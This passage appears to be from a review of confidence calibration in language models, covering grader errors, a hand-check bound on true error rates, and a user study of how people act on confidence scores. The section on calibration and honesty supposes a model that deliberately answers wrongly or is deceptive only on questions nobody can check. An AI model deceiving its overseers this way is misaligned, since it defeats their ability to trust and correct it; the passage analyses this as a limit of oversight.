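Mistakes that the grader shares with the model are worse than random grading errors because they are likely to occur where the model is most confident. The model can give a popular misconception as its answer, the confidence adapter can assign it high confidence, and the grader can mark it correct. Giving the grader a reference answer reduces this risk because grading then requires comparing two answers rather than recalling the fact. The reference can still be wrong or out of date.

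Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer a way to limit the damage with a small number of human grades. Every wrong answer is either one that the grader catches or one that it lets through, so

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{error rate the grader finds} + \text{rate of wrong answers it passes}.$$

A developer can estimate the second term from hand-checked answers and add it to the measured error rate. For one dataset with long answers, the researchers checked 100 answers by hand. Grading with a standard measure of word overlap produced 45 mistakes, a simpler measure produced 13, and a language model with a carefully chosen cutoff produced 4. With the language model as the grader, the true error rate was at most 5 points higher than the measured one, on average, so a measured rate of 3% could mean a true rate of 8%.

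The correction works only if the people who check the answers are more accurate than the grader. For trivia, they can look up the facts. For a new scientific claim or a long piece of legal reasoning, experts may disagree or share the same mistake, and calibration then measures agreement with the accepted view.

### Calibration, truth and honesty

A calibrated model can state many falsehoods, as long as its confidence in them is suitably low. Its confidence also applies only to what the grader checked. If a grader marks a medical answer correct because it names the right drug, high confidence doesn't show that the dose is right or that the answer mentions a dangerous side effect.

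Calibration also differs from honesty, which concerns whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true. Suppose a base model deliberately gives wrong answers to one kind of question. An adapter trained on graded examples could learn to give those answers a confidence of 0.05. The confidence would be calibrated, but the base model would be no more honest. A model could also honestly report a confidence that is far too high.

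An operator who wants to stop wrong answers can use the adapter without knowing why they are wrong, but only for questions that someone can grade. If a model were accurate on questions that people could check and deceptive on others, the graded set would contain no examples of the deception, so training would not teach the adapter to lower confidence there. Good calibration on checkable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted on questions nobody can check.

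### What people do with the number

When the user decides what to do with an answer, the benefit of better confidence scores also depends on how people respond to them. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with 181 participants from the United States, about 20 for each version of the experiment. Each participant answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 60 taken from MMLU. In the main versions, they saw Mistral 7B Instruct's answer and a confidence score before giving their own answer.

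The scores came from untrained self-judgement, a trained confidence method or a random number generator. With the trained method, participants accepted the model's answer more often when the score was high than when it was low. The untrained scores were mostly close together, so they did little to help participants decide which answers to accept. Participants largely ignored the random scores.

The last result offers limited reassurance because participants learned after every question whether the answer was right, so they could soon discover that the random scores were useless. Most users of a real product don't get such feedback and might follow a worthless score for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that confidence might also matter more in practice, where users can't otherwise tell whether the model is reliable.

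The study did not show that trained confidence raises average accuracy. Participants who saw different kinds of confidence score had about the same accuracy on average, and those who did worst improved the most. Performance differed most between having the model's answers and not having them. With 20 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of less than about 6 points between two versions would be hard to distinguish from chance.

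People might use confidence sensibly and still gain little, because a low score helps only if they have a better answer available. MMLU questions have four options and are often difficult for people without special training. Someone who would otherwise guess has a 25% chance of being right, so it makes sense to accept the model's answer even at a confidence of 45%. Some participants seem to have done roughly this. One reported being comfortable with scores above 40, and another accepted most answers above 45 but reconsidered those below it.

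An expert, or a user with time to look up the answer, could gain much more from the same scores. In an earlier attempt, Kapoor and colleagues used more accurate answers from GPT-3.5, and participants accepted nearly all of them, so the scores had little room to change their decisions. Confidence scores are likely to help most when the model is often wrong and the user can do better on the questions it gets wrong. A trial of a product should therefore measure its actual users' final accuracy with and without the scores, as well as the time they spend checking.
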